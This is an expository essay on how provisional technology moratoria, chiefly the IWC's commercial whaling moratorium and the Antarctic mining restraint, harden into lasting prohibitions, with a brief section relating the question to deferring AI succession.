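# Temporary moratoria on technology that became lasting prohibitions

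## What a moratorium is and what it means for one to harden

A moratorium is a provisional halt to some activity. Governments, treaty bodies and groups of scientists have adopted many since the middle of the twentieth century, usually because they disagreed about whether to allow something and wanted time to study it or negotiate. Many of these halts ended within a few years, more or less as planned, but some did not. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits for whales, voted to reduce every commercial limit to zero and to reassess the decision by 1990. The limits are still zero today.

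A moratorium has hardened when people adopted it as a provisional measure but it now works as a lasting ban. Understanding how that happens requires first knowing what makes a halt provisional, which takes some care because people use the word "moratorium" loosely.

### The parts of a moratorium

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an emperor could let a debtor defer payment without cancelling the debt. The modern sense is somewhat similar. *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025), a legal study of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, points out that rights and duties generally continue to exist under a moratorium. The parties agree only that nobody will perform or enforce them, either for a set period or indefinitely.

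In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria from diplomacy and science, while earlier studies had covered at most two. They define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. They argue that a moratorium is essentially provisional, even when nobody has written down how it will end. Anyone who sets one up has to decide its scope, its actors and the conditions for ending it.

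A moratorium's scope is the list of activities that must stop. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by splicing together DNA from different sources. The request did not cover the rest of the field. Herzog and Parson note, in discussing human cloning, that setting the scope is awkward. A broad scope stops valuable research, but a narrow one can become irrelevant as researchers develop techniques outside it.

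A moratorium involves the people who adopt it and the people it binds. These may be the same people, as with the scientists of 1974, and then little but persuasion keeps them to it. When one body restrains another, as when the US Congress bars researchers from using federal money for certain work, law or funding backs the restraint.

A moratorium's termination conditions are what must happen for it to end. A treaty of 2000 between the United States and Mexico barred drilling for ten years in a strip along their new boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, so its condition was a date. The 1974 committee asked for restraint until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. That condition was an external fact, and there was no agreed test for whether it had been met. Other moratoria end by a decision under some voting rule, and many combine these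 kinds of condition. The default, meaning what happens if nobody makes a decision, also matters. Singh and colleagues describe a 2018 agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean under which the halt runs for sixteen years and then renews itself every five years unless a party objects. Without the renewal clause, the halt would lapse after sixteen years.

Herzog and Parson also caution that other people will apply the conditions later, however carefully the adopters word them, and that the conditions may work only as guidelines or shared expectations. This affects how long a moratorium lasts.

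### Prohibition, regulation and the de facto moratorium

A prohibition is a ban that legislators do not expect to end. Regulation lets the activity continue within limits. A moratorium lies between consent and prohibition. It can lead to prohibition, or the activity can resume, with or without rules.

A de facto moratorium is harder to see because it works through inaction, funding rules or withheld approvals, with no formal ban. American research on in vitro fertilisation came under one in 1980, when the Ethics Advisory Board lost its funding and ceased to exist. Federal rules allowed the government to fund such research only after the board had reviewed it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan traces the halt to the executive branch's failure to set up a board that its own regulations called for. The European Union had a similar episode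 in 1999, when twelve member states, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified crops until stricter rules were in place. The Union's official position is that there was never a moratorium.

The choice of label is often political. Cook-Deegan separates true suspensions from cases in which "moratorium" means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". In the debate over deep-sea mining, governments seem to choose their wording carefully. Singh and colleagues counted twenty-five states in favour of a "precautionary pause" as of August 2024, six in favour of a moratorium and only one, France, in favour of a ban. On their reading, members could end a pause whenever they were willing to, whereas a formal moratorium has explicit conditions or a fixed term, and an agreed process for lifting it. By mid-2026, combined support for a pause or a moratorium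 had grown to forty-three governments, according to a campaign lawyer quoted by the Pacific Islands News Association.

### Four routes to hardening

A moratorium hardens when it comes to operate as a lasting ban, in law or in practice. Continuing after its end date, or after the event that was supposed to end it, is a better sign of hardening than length alone. The halt to drilling along the US–Mexican boundary lasted fairly long but never hardened. It ended in 2014, after an extension, because the two countries had by then agreed on how to develop the shared oil and gas.

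A moratorium can harden into a lasting prohibition in at least four ways. The simplest is conversion, in which the parties replace the moratorium with a ban. The members of the London Convention, the treaty on dumping waste at sea, suspended the dumping of radioactive waste in 1983 while experts assessed the risks, and in 1993 they amended the treaty to forbid it.

A moratorium can also harden without any change to its text, because those who want to end it cannot gather the votes. Whaling is the standard example. The International Whaling Commission's scientists reported in 1990 that some stocks could bear a limited hunt, but the catch limits stayed at zero.

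Repeatedly renewing a short ban gives the same result. Since the mid-1990s Congress has used a rider, a clause in a yearly spending law that lapses unless legislators repeat it, to bar federal money for research that destroys human embryos. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, legislators had repeated it every year. Cook-Deegan observed in 1997 that such language was temporary only because it was in a yearly spending law, and that the intent was a permanent ban on funding. Members of the World Trade Organization also kept extending a five-year bar, agreed in 1994, on one kind of complaint about intellectual property. They were still extending it in December 2015, without substantive discussion.

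Finally, a norm can hold without binding law. The main nuclear powers stopped test explosions in the 1990s, several of them by unilateral declaration. France resumed testing in 1995 but returned to its moratorium soon afterwards, following international protests. The 1996 treaty that would make the halt binding has never entered into force, but Herzog and Parson found in 2016 that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing the halt.

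How a lasting moratorium can be undone depends on how it hardened. Lifting a converted ban takes a new amendment, and ending a moratorium that has merely stayed in place takes votes that its opponents have so far lacked. A rider lapses in any year its supporters fail to get it into the bill, and a single government can break a testing norm by its own order. Riders and testing norms have both lasted for decades, which is more surprising because they look easier to undo.

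### Is a ban with a review clause a moratorium?

The definition is hard to apply to bans that come up for review. The best-known case is the 1991 Madrid Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty. Its article on mining is titled "Prohibition of mineral resource activities" and has no expiry date, but after fifty years the parties may hold a conference to review it. Singh and colleagues call this a moratorium of at least fifty years, and Herzog and Parson also call it a moratorium. Yet Herzog and Parson call the 1993 amendment on radioactive dumping a ban, even though it comes up for review every twenty-five years.

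The terms used for legal measures don't reliably show whether they are temporary. The whaling moratorium, as printed in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, provides that catch limits for the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter shall be zero". It promises to keep the provision under review but sets no end date. The rule that created a whale sanctuary in the Indian Ocean, reprinted in the US Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, is worded as a "prohibition", but it was to apply for ten years unless the International Whaling Commission decided otherwise. The members later gave it a new end date of 24 October 1992, as the Australian Treaty Series' *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989) records. Without further action by the members, the prohibition would have lapsed and the moratorium would have continued.

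A ban is not a moratorium merely because it can be reversed, since that would make every ban a moratorium. Singh and colleagues note that states can overturn even a "permanent" ban if they decide to revisit it.

A more useful test, which Herzog and Parson used to choose their cases, is whether at least some proponents clearly intended the suspension to be conditional or limited in time. The whaling decision passes because it came with a scientific assessment meant to inform what happened next. The dumping amendment fails because its supporters were by then replacing a moratorium with something they meant to last. The Madrid Protocol barely passes, because the United States insisted on a way out while environmental groups would have preferred a complete ban. One weakness of the test is that people who vote for the same text may intend different things and may not be candid about their intentions.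 Still, the Protocol belongs in the discussion on either reading, because it followed a voluntary halt, a moratorium by any definition, that the Antarctic parties had adopted while they negotiated a mining treaty.

### Purposes, and the expectation of hardening

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three ideal types by what people want from them. In a risk-management moratorium, the adopters suspend an activity because its dangers look serious and are poorly understood, and they use the time to do research and write safety rules. The clearest example is recombinant DNA research, which scientists stopped in 1974. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and resumed most of the work under new precautions.

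In a bargaining moratorium, parties that know their material interests fairly well agree to refrain from tempting acts that could wreck a negotiation. Danger is less of a concern. For example, the United States held off drilling near the Mexican boundary so that Mexico would not fear losing its share of the oil before the two countries had a treaty.

Principled-conflict moratoria arise when some opponents hold that the activity is wrong in itself. No finding about risk would remove that objection, so even a good assessment does not settle the dispute. Other kinds of moratoria can also harden. The moratorium on nuclear testing and the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica are both bargaining moratoria under this scheme, and both have lasted for decades.

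A moratorium can also have more than one purpose. Herzog and Parson find that seven of their twelve cases fit cleanly into one type. The other five, including whaling, radioactive dumping and Antarctic mining, do not. In their explanation, people with a principled objection would prefer a ban but usually lack the support to get one, so they ask for a moratorium, which people who worry only about risk can also support. The resulting measure takes the form of a risk-management moratorium and includes a scientific review, but some of its strongest supporters do not intend to let the review decide anything.

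Herzog and Parson suggest that such opponents may accept a provisional measure because they regard it as a ban in all but name, or as a success around which to rally supporters. Or they may expect conditions to shift in their favour while the moratorium is in force, so that they can keep it indefinitely or "harden it into a full prohibition". This is a conjecture about motives, and the outcomes cannot prove it, since campaigners with no such plan might have achieved the same result. The dumping case gives it some support, because Greenpeace responded roughly as one would expect of an organisation that did not plan to accept a reassuring assessment. When the moratorium began in 1983, Greenpeace doubted that a scientific assessment would sway the states determined to go on dumping, and added that dumping raised political, social and moral issues as well as environmental ones.

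Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2011), in *Moratoria in international politics*, reached a compatible conclusion by comparing the whaling moratorium with the European one on genetically modified products. Both formally postponed a decision until there was more science, but they found that the European moratorium served to ease political tension while the Union was under pressure from its member states and the United States, and that the whaling moratorium was a moral denunciation of killing whales. The European authorities began approving genetically modified products again in 2004. If they are right about these purposes, the stated reason for a moratorium is a poor guide to how long it will last.

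### Why whaling and mining serve as precedents

Whaling and mining are industries, so calling them contested technologies is a bit of a stretch. Whalers had worked commercially for more than a century before the Commission began to regulate them. People still use these cases as precedents for new technologies, partly because they have nothing better. Only five of Herzog and Parson's twelve moratoria concern science and technology, and all five are biomedical.

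Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies that governments considered and then gave up, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. It notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because unbuilt machines leave little trace. But a cancelled project usually has no termination conditions and nobody waiting for it to resume, so it reveals little about how long a provisional halt lasts. The industrial cases have both termination conditions and people waiting to resume. They also show how a treaty body that states created to manage an activity can turn to stopping it, which is the reason Singh and colleagues give for comparing whaling with seabed mining.

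Herzog and Parson expect a moratorium on a new activity to disturb fewer established interests than one on an existing activity. They also expect it to be less stable, because scientific progress keeps changing what the activity is and what people object to. A moratorium on an old industry may therefore be more likely to last than one on a new technology, even if it is harder to impose.

### AI succession and the long reflection

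The same question about duration comes up in arguments over AI succession, the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who shape, and perhaps populate, the future. A deferral postpones succession without ruling it out. Writing about advanced AI in general, Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, which Maas defines as withholding a technology indefinitely. Maas reports that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have generally thought that humanity should build advanced AI eventually. Someone who likewise thinks succession should happen eventually could accept a thirty-year deferral but would have strong reason to oppose one that hardened. Someone who thinks succession would be a disaster might support the deferral in the hope that it would harden.

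Two books by philosophers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe, settles moral questions before it takes irreversible steps. A deferral of AI succession could make room for such a period, but only if it lasted long enough for people to do the thinking and they could end it if they concluded that they should. A deferral that collapsed after five years would be too short, and one that had hardened could leave people unable to act on their conclusion.

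## Commercial whaling and the votes needed to end a pause

In 1972 delegates to the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, in Stockholm, called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. They had no power to impose one, but the International Whaling Commission did, and it agreed to one ten years later. Governments had set up the Commission under a 1946 treaty to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission regulates whaling mainly through the Schedule, a binding annex to the treaty that contains the catch limits and, in one paragraph, the moratorium.

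### From Stockholm to the vote of 1982

Supporters presented the moratorium to the Commission as ordinary resource management. In 1974 the American commissioner asked for a ten-year moratorium because whalers were catching fewer fin whales for the same effort and the data behind the catch limits were very uncertain. Swedish delegates said in 1979 that they would discuss reopening whaling afterwards if the science allowed it. In 1981 the British said they had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) collects these statements from the meeting records. Morishita worked at a Japanese fisheries institute and was arguing for whaling, so the selection isn't neutral, but the statements do show that supporters repeatedly described the moratorium as temporary.

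Meanwhile the Commission was growing. Any government can join by notifying the United States, without the existing members' approval. Caron (1995), in *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*, records that the United States pressed some countries to join. In December 1978 the American Secretary of Commerce threatened Chile, South Korea and Peru with a formal finding that they were undermining whale conservation, which could have led to a ban on imports of their fish. All three joined, but in 1982 Chile abstained and the other two voted against the moratorium. Much of its support came from countries with little or no whaling of their own, among them Kenya, Oman, Egypt, the Seychelles and several Caribbean islands.

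The moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. An amendment to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count, so the moratorium needed 24 of 32 votes. If two of the abstainers had voted no, it would have failed, because 25 out of 34 is 73.5 per cent.

The result was paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which set an open-ended limit of zero on commercial catches from all stocks. Members had to keep the limit under review based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, they also had to assess its effect on the stocks and consider changing it and setting other limits.

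The catch limits for the most depleted whale stocks were already zero before the moratorium. For the 1982/83 season in the Southern Hemisphere, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* allowed a catch of 7,072 minke whales, the smallest of the whales hunted there on a large scale. The only other southern species with a limit above zero was Bryde's whale, with 165 animals off Peru. In those waters, the moratorium therefore mainly ended the hunting of a species that was still plentiful.

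### What the scientists found

For their review, the Comprehensive Assessment, the Commission's scientists examined the size of each stock, its recent trend and how fast it could reproduce. They based their 1990 finding that a limited hunt was possible on this work. Later findings, which Morishita quotes from the Commission's website, were mixed but fairly encouraging. The Antarctic had several hundred thousand minke whales, and humpbacks in many areas were increasing by about 10 per cent a year. Blue whales in the Antarctic were still scarce, and the scientists thought two species of large whale, the North Atlantic and North Pacific right whales, were in danger of extinction.

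The scientists also had to work out how many whales people could safely kill. According to the International Whaling Commission's history of the moratorium, they recognised that their data were limited and would remain so. They spent more than eight years on a formula that could cope with this, the Revised Management Procedure. It sets a catch limit for a single stock that has to remain safe even if whalers misreported their past catches or an environmental disaster kills a large part of the stock. The formula is so cautious that almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if governments applied it to them, according to Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the Commission's Scientific Committee whom Morishita cites. It still gave limits above zero for abundant stocks, such as some minke whales.

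The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended a draft of the formula in 1992, and the Commission accepted it. In 1993 the Committee finished the remaining technical work and again recommended the result unanimously. The Commission praised the work but did not adopt it. The Committee's chairman, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned on 26 May 1993. In a letter that Morishita reprints in full, Hammond wrote that the reasons for not adopting the formula were "nothing to do with science" and that some commissioners had quoted the Committee's report out of context to make those reasons look scientific. The members left unsettled how they would set limits if whaling resumed, although, as Hammond pointed out, they could have adopted the formula without lifting the moratorium.

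Hammond is a more credible witness than the whaling governments, which had an interest in the outcome. He had worked on the Committee since 1981 and came from a country that opposed whaling. But his letter doesn't show that the Commission broke its own rules, because members had promised to consider other catch limits and could do so while voting against them every time.

### An inspection scheme that never arrived

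The Commission accepted the formula in 1994, but required members to agree on a scheme of inspection and observation before anyone used it. This was reasonable on its face, as Morishita concedes, since whalers can exceed even a cautious limit if nobody checks. Negotiators had to decide how many international observers the ships would carry, how closely to track the ships, and who would pay for the whole scheme. They also had to find a way to trace whale meat on sale, perhaps with a DNA register of every whale killed.

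The talks lasted more than ten years and took over forty meetings, by Morishita's count. In 2004 the Commission's chairman proposed a package under which paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a fixed day and, for the first five years or so, whalers could hunt only in national waters. Some governments considered it a good basis for further work. Others objected to its controls, to its division of the costs, and to any link between completing the scheme and lifting the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version as an amendment to the Schedule and lost the vote 23 to 29, with 5 abstentions. A year later the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further work.

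Each side blamed the other. Opponents of whaling said that the whaling countries had resisted international observers and refused to pay for enforcement. Morishita says that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents added another, and infers that the opponents did not want the negotiations to finish. That motive is hard to verify from outside, but the dispute over linkage suggests that some governments would have opposed resuming whaling even with a perfect inspection scheme. If so, the scheme could not have worked as a condition for ending the moratorium, because meeting that condition required the agreement of governments that did not want the moratorium to end.

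### Three quarters to get in, three quarters to get out

The exit threshold is the share of votes needed to lift a restraint. For the whaling moratorium, it is at least three quarters of the governments voting yes or no, the same share needed to impose it. A blocking minority of more than a quarter can therefore keep the moratorium in place. If 68 governments vote, for example, it takes 51 to lift the moratorium and 18 to keep it.

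The moratorium persists mainly because the members who want to end it are the ones who have to win a vote. The threshold alone explains little, since it applies equally to members who want to set new limits at zero. Caron notes that the moratorium's terms called for reassessment but not for reapproval. Most baleen whale limits in the 1982 tables had applied to a named season, so members had to agree on new figures for the next one. Paragraph 10(e) covered its first season "and thereafter", so the limits stay at zero if the Commission meets and decides nothing.

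Four votes show how much depended on this, including Japan's attempt in 2005. In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, members passed a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32, according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a report by anti-whaling campaigners in Scoop. In 2018 members defeated a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. In 2024 they passed a resolution that, among other things, supported continuing the moratorium, by 37 votes to 12 with 8 abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). The table treats all four as if they were votes on the moratorium itself.

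| Year | Votes on the whaling side | Votes on the other side | Votes needed to lift the moratorium | Share in favour of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 23 | 29 | 39 of 52 | 55.8% |
| 2006 | 33 | 32 | 49 of 65 | 49.2% |
| 2018 | 27 | 41 | 51 of 68 | 60.3% |
| 2024 | 12 | 37 | 37 of 49 | 75.5% |

Pro-whaling countries never came close to the three-quarters majority needed to end the pause. Even in 2006, when they had a simple majority, they were 16 votes short.

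If members had adopted the moratorium for a fixed term, they would have needed a three-quarters majority to renew it. If governments had still voted as they did, the moratorium would have lapsed in 2005, 2006 and 2018. Japan clearly lost the 2018 vote, but the 41 votes against it would have been ten too few to renew the moratorium. In 2024 it would have survived with exactly the 37 votes it needed.

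If a simple majority had been enough to lift the moratorium, the whaling side would have won only in 2006, by a single vote. In the other three years, most of the governments that voted either way were against whaling. So the high threshold may have saved the moratorium in 2006, but it did not preserve a measure that most members wanted to end.

The exercise is only illustrative, because the motions were different. A government might back a nonbinding declaration but hesitate to reopen the hunt. The 2024 resolution dealt mainly with countries' duties under the law of the sea, and Peru and Colombia abstained because they are not parties to the relevant convention, though they said they supported the resolution in spirit. Attendance also affects the result. Only 57 of the Commission's 88 members had the right to vote by the time of the 2024 resolution, and several delegates from developing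 countries had struggled to get visas. If renewal had depended on a vote, both sides would have recruited and lobbied differently.

The three-quarters threshold has also frustrated opponents of whaling. Countries around the South Atlantic have sought a whale sanctuary there since 1998. In 2024 their proposal received 40 votes to 14, with 3 abstentions, which was 74.1 per cent of the votes for and against. Campaigners said in Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024) that they had lost by one vote, and the proposal would have passed if one opponent had abstained. A three-quarters rule favours whatever policy is already in place, and before 1982 it made a whaling moratorium harder to adopt.

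The Commission has since shown that it can deliberately change a default. Indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and St Vincent and the Grenadines have separate subsistence limits. These used to expire every few years, and the hunters' governments then had to win approval again. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in 2018 members voted 58 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for an amendment that included limited automatic renewal. The limits now extend for six years at a time if the scientists find that they won't harm the stock and the hunt has stayed much the same. In 2024 the Commission extended them by consensus. The 2018 vote also shows that members can reach a three-quarters majority when the two camps aren't opposed.

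### From uncertain numbers to the wrongness of killing whales

The official reason for the moratorium was that scientists did not know enough about whale stocks. By the early 1990s they knew enough to recommend a way of setting catch limits, but many governments still voted against ending the moratorium. Their reasons had changed, or perhaps the governments had become more open about them.

Moral objections were present from the start. The Commission's own history lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the factors behind the 1982 decision, alongside scientific uncertainty. In 1979 the British delegation had said that resumption should depend on the recovery of stocks and on better methods of killing, and estimates of whale numbers could not settle the second condition.

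The change is clearest in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which the Commission created in 1994, the same year it accepted the catch formula. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) bans commercial whaling around Antarctica "irrespective of the conservation status" of the stocks there. The Commission reviews the sanctuary every ten years, but the ban is designed so that a finding that minke whales are abundant is no reason to reopen the hunt. Japan objected to the ban as it applied to minke whales. Lieberman, Gray and Groom's description of the whaling moratorium as a moral denunciation fits the sanctuary better than it fits the debates before 1982.

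In 2010 the Commission's chairman and vice-chairman proposed a ten-year arrangement. Paragraph 10(e) would stay in the Schedule and the Commission would accept the whaling that was already going on. In return, the whaling countries would cut their catches substantially. Members could not agree. Morishita argues that anyone who wanted to protect whales should have accepted the deal, and gives three reasons why so many did not: campaign groups and the media fought the proposal and spread the view that it meant the collapse of the moratorium, many of those groups raise money from the conflict, and most governments lose nothing at home by opposing whaling.

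This may be partly right, but a government could also have good reasons to reject the deal. Accepting some commercial whaling might have made it harder to refuse more after the ten years ended. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports that Japan regarded the demand to end its Antarctic hunt as a main obstacle, so the failure had more than one cause.

Still, the whaling countries have a serious complaint. They belonged to a body whose treaty refers to developing their industry and requires catch limits to be based on scientific findings. Other members told them the suspension was temporary and named the work that had to be done before it could end. After scientists did that work, those members declined to act on it, and some said no result would have changed their minds. Japan's commissioner, Kazuo Shima, said in 1993, "We should not permit religious arguments in this field."

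The usual reply to the charge of bad faith is that paragraph 10(e) obliged members only to consider new limits, and that sovereign governments may vote as they like. This is probably correct as law, but the charge is about what supporters told others to expect. Changes of government weaken that charge. The delegates who spoke in 1981 may have been sincere, and their successors may have taken a different position because public attitudes to whales had changed. Opponents of whaling could also point out that whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, many of them under limits that the Commission itself had set.

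Recent supporters of the moratorium put less weight on whether whaling is wrong in itself. The 2024 resolution refers to the full recovery of whale populations, their role in marine ecosystems and the growing threats from human activity. At the same meeting, delegates discussed ship strikes, entanglement in fishing gear, plastic and climate change. These reasons are factual rather than moral, but nobody has said how far the threats would have to decline before whaling could resume, so in practice they give the moratorium no clearer an end than the moral objection does.

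Officials outside the Commission also began to use the moratorium as a reason for their own restrictions. In 1997 and 2000, Japan asked the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, to relax its controls on Antarctic minke whales. According to Morishita, the CITES secretariat agreed both times that the whales did not meet the criteria for the strictest list. In 2000 it still recommended rejecting the request because the moratorium was in force. Both requests fell short of the required two-thirds majority.

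### Objections, permits and departures

Countries could also keep whaling without winning the vote, because under the 1946 treaty an amendment to the Schedule does not bind a government that objects to it in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e). Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the zero limits still don't apply to them, although Russia now has only a subsistence hunt. Norway resumed commercial whaling in June 1993, a few weeks after the Commission shelved the catch formula, and planned to take 296 minke whales that year.

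The United States put pressure on countries that objected to the pause. Under a 1979 law, if the Secretary of Commerce found that a country was weakening the Commission's work, the Secretary of State had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, but continued to hunt under another article of the treaty, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for research. Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme before the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the programme's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales Japan was killing. Japan launched a new Antarctic programme the following year.

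Iceland voted against the moratorium but lodged no objection, and it left the Commission in 1992. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), which contains the moratorium. The reservation was in effect a late objection, and eighteen governments protested. Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that year.

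Japan left the Commission in 2019, after losing the 2018 vote. It now hunts commercially as a non-member, and its recent catches include North Pacific fin whales, a stock the Commission's scientists last assessed in 1975.

These exits probably helped the moratorium to last. A country that can whale under an objection has less need to overturn the rule for everyone, and a country that leaves loses its vote, so the whaling side's 12 votes in 2024 did not include Japan's. If the treaty had bound every member, the whaling countries might have fought harder over the voting threshold, or more of them might have left and set up a rival body. Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands founded a regional commission for marine mammals in 1992, but it has not replaced the International Whaling Commission. Because of these exits, the moratorium has never stopped all commercial whaling.

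The moratorium has coincided with a large fall in the number of whales killed, but much of the decline came earlier. Whalers took nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. The limits that the Commission set in 1982 for the following seasons add up to roughly 11,000, excluding the minke whales of the north-eastern Atlantic, for which there is no figure. *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026), an article on a French environmental news site, gives a total of more than 45,000 since 1986, or a little over 1,100 a year. This total is approximate and comes from a secondary source, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the annual catch would be far below its level before the moratorium.

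### Hobart, and the three countries still whaling

The Commission met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, forty years after the moratorium took effect. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). OceanCare's *IWC70* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that the South Atlantic sanctuary failed again.

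The resolution needed only a simple majority, but passing it would not have lifted the moratorium, because a resolution doesn't change the Schedule. The Commission now has 89 members, so if all of them voted, lifting the moratorium would take 67 votes and 23 could block it.

Antigua had submitted similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024. Antigua and St Lucia had both voted for the moratorium in 1982. Brazil, which voted against it, now leads the campaign for the sanctuary. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026), a conservationist's account of the debate in Antigua, lists the country's long diplomatic relationship with Japan among the government's reasons. It also cites a survey from June 2026 in which about two thirds of Antiguans and Barbudans opposed commercial whaling. A government's vote at the Commission can evidently differ from what its public wants, which is another reason to interpret the vote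 totals cautiously.

Norway still hunts under its 1982 objection. Japan hunts from outside the Commission and is trying to revive demand. In August 2026 its factory ship, the Kangei Maru, called at Hakata for the first time, and the owners said they hoped to get more people in Fukuoka to eat whale meat, as Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* reported.

Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 that would permanently ban commercial whaling (Williams, 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*). For 2026, the authorities had allowed a catch of 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, and whalers had killed 80 fin whales by September. An earlier, interim government had issued licences that run until 2029. The country's last active whaling company told Reuters that it expected to survive this attempt at a ban too (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2026, *Iceland's Last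 Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*). If parliament passes the bill, Norway and Japan will be the only countries that still hunt whales commercially.

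## Antarctic mining and what happens if nobody acts

The default, meaning the rule that applies if nobody acts, helps keep the whaling limits at zero, and it mattered even more in Antarctica. In the 1970s governments agreed to hold off mining there while they negotiated rules for it. They finished the rules in 1988 but never brought them into force, and in 1991 they adopted a ban with no end date instead.

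Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze those claims. The treaty's voting members, the Consultative Parties, decide unanimously. They left minerals out of the treaty because they thought it was too early to address them.

### A restraint with no end date

The subject came up again in 1970, when prospecting companies asked about working in the ocean around Antarctica, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the Antarctic Treaty handbook. In 1975 the treaty parties noted a "need for restraint" while they looked for a solution. In 1976 they drew up principles at a special meeting in Paris, and in 1977 they urged their nationals and other states to refrain from all exploration and exploitation "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime". Herzog and Parson date the voluntary moratorium to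 1976, but its main text is the 1977 recommendation.

The halt was therefore to end when governments reached an agreement. The parties said they lacked adequate data on environmental harm and commissioned studies, but no study could end the halt by itself. The scientists they consulted had concluded that the risks of mining were great, though not great enough to rule it out from the start. Few people involved at this stage seem to have thought of the halt as a step towards a ban. The parties expected to write rules for mining, and they wanted to stop anyone from starting early and spoiling the negotiation.

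The restraint only urged people to refrain from mining, so a determined government could have ignored it. But it had no expiry date, and it included no provision for mining to begin if the negotiations took longer than hoped or failed.

### The convention that one refusal could stop

Fourteen Consultative Parties opened negotiations in Wellington in June 1982. When the negotiations ended there on 2 June 1988, there were twenty parties, and they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) by consensus. It would have permitted mining under strict conditions.

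A company could have prospected without a permit from the convention's institutions. To explore for a specific deposit or develop one, it would have needed a permit and an approved plan, and it could have worked only in an area that a new commission had opened. Anyone approving an activity would first have had to judge that safe technology existed, that someone could respond to accidents, and that the activity would not significantly harm things such as air and water quality, wildlife populations or the climate. Operators would have been strictly liable for environmental damage. No government could have applied for an exploration permit until a separate liability agreement was in force for it.

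The most delicate question was who would decide. Each open area would have a committee of ten states, four with territorial claims and six without. Any state that claimed the area would have a seat, as would the United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no claims but reserved a basis for making them. Approving a mining plan would require two thirds of the votes, including a majority of both the claimant and non-claimant states.

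Because of this design, a single refusal could prevent the convention from taking effect. Article 62 required ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties, including every state needed to set up the institutions in every part of Antarctica. A committee for the Australian sector, for example, could not exist without Australia. The negotiators agreed in their Final Act, the record of what they had settled, that this requirement covered all seven claimants and the two superpowers.

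Nine of the twelve original parties to the Antarctic Treaty therefore had a veto. Belgium, Japan or South Africa could have stayed out without stopping the convention, so Herzog and Parson slightly overstate the requirement when they write that all the original parties had to ratify it.

In 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the mining convention. Either refusal alone would have kept it from entering into force. They acted after the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), which represents environmental groups at treaty meetings, had campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica" (MercoPress, 2016). The UN General Assembly passed a resolution in favour of the park that year.

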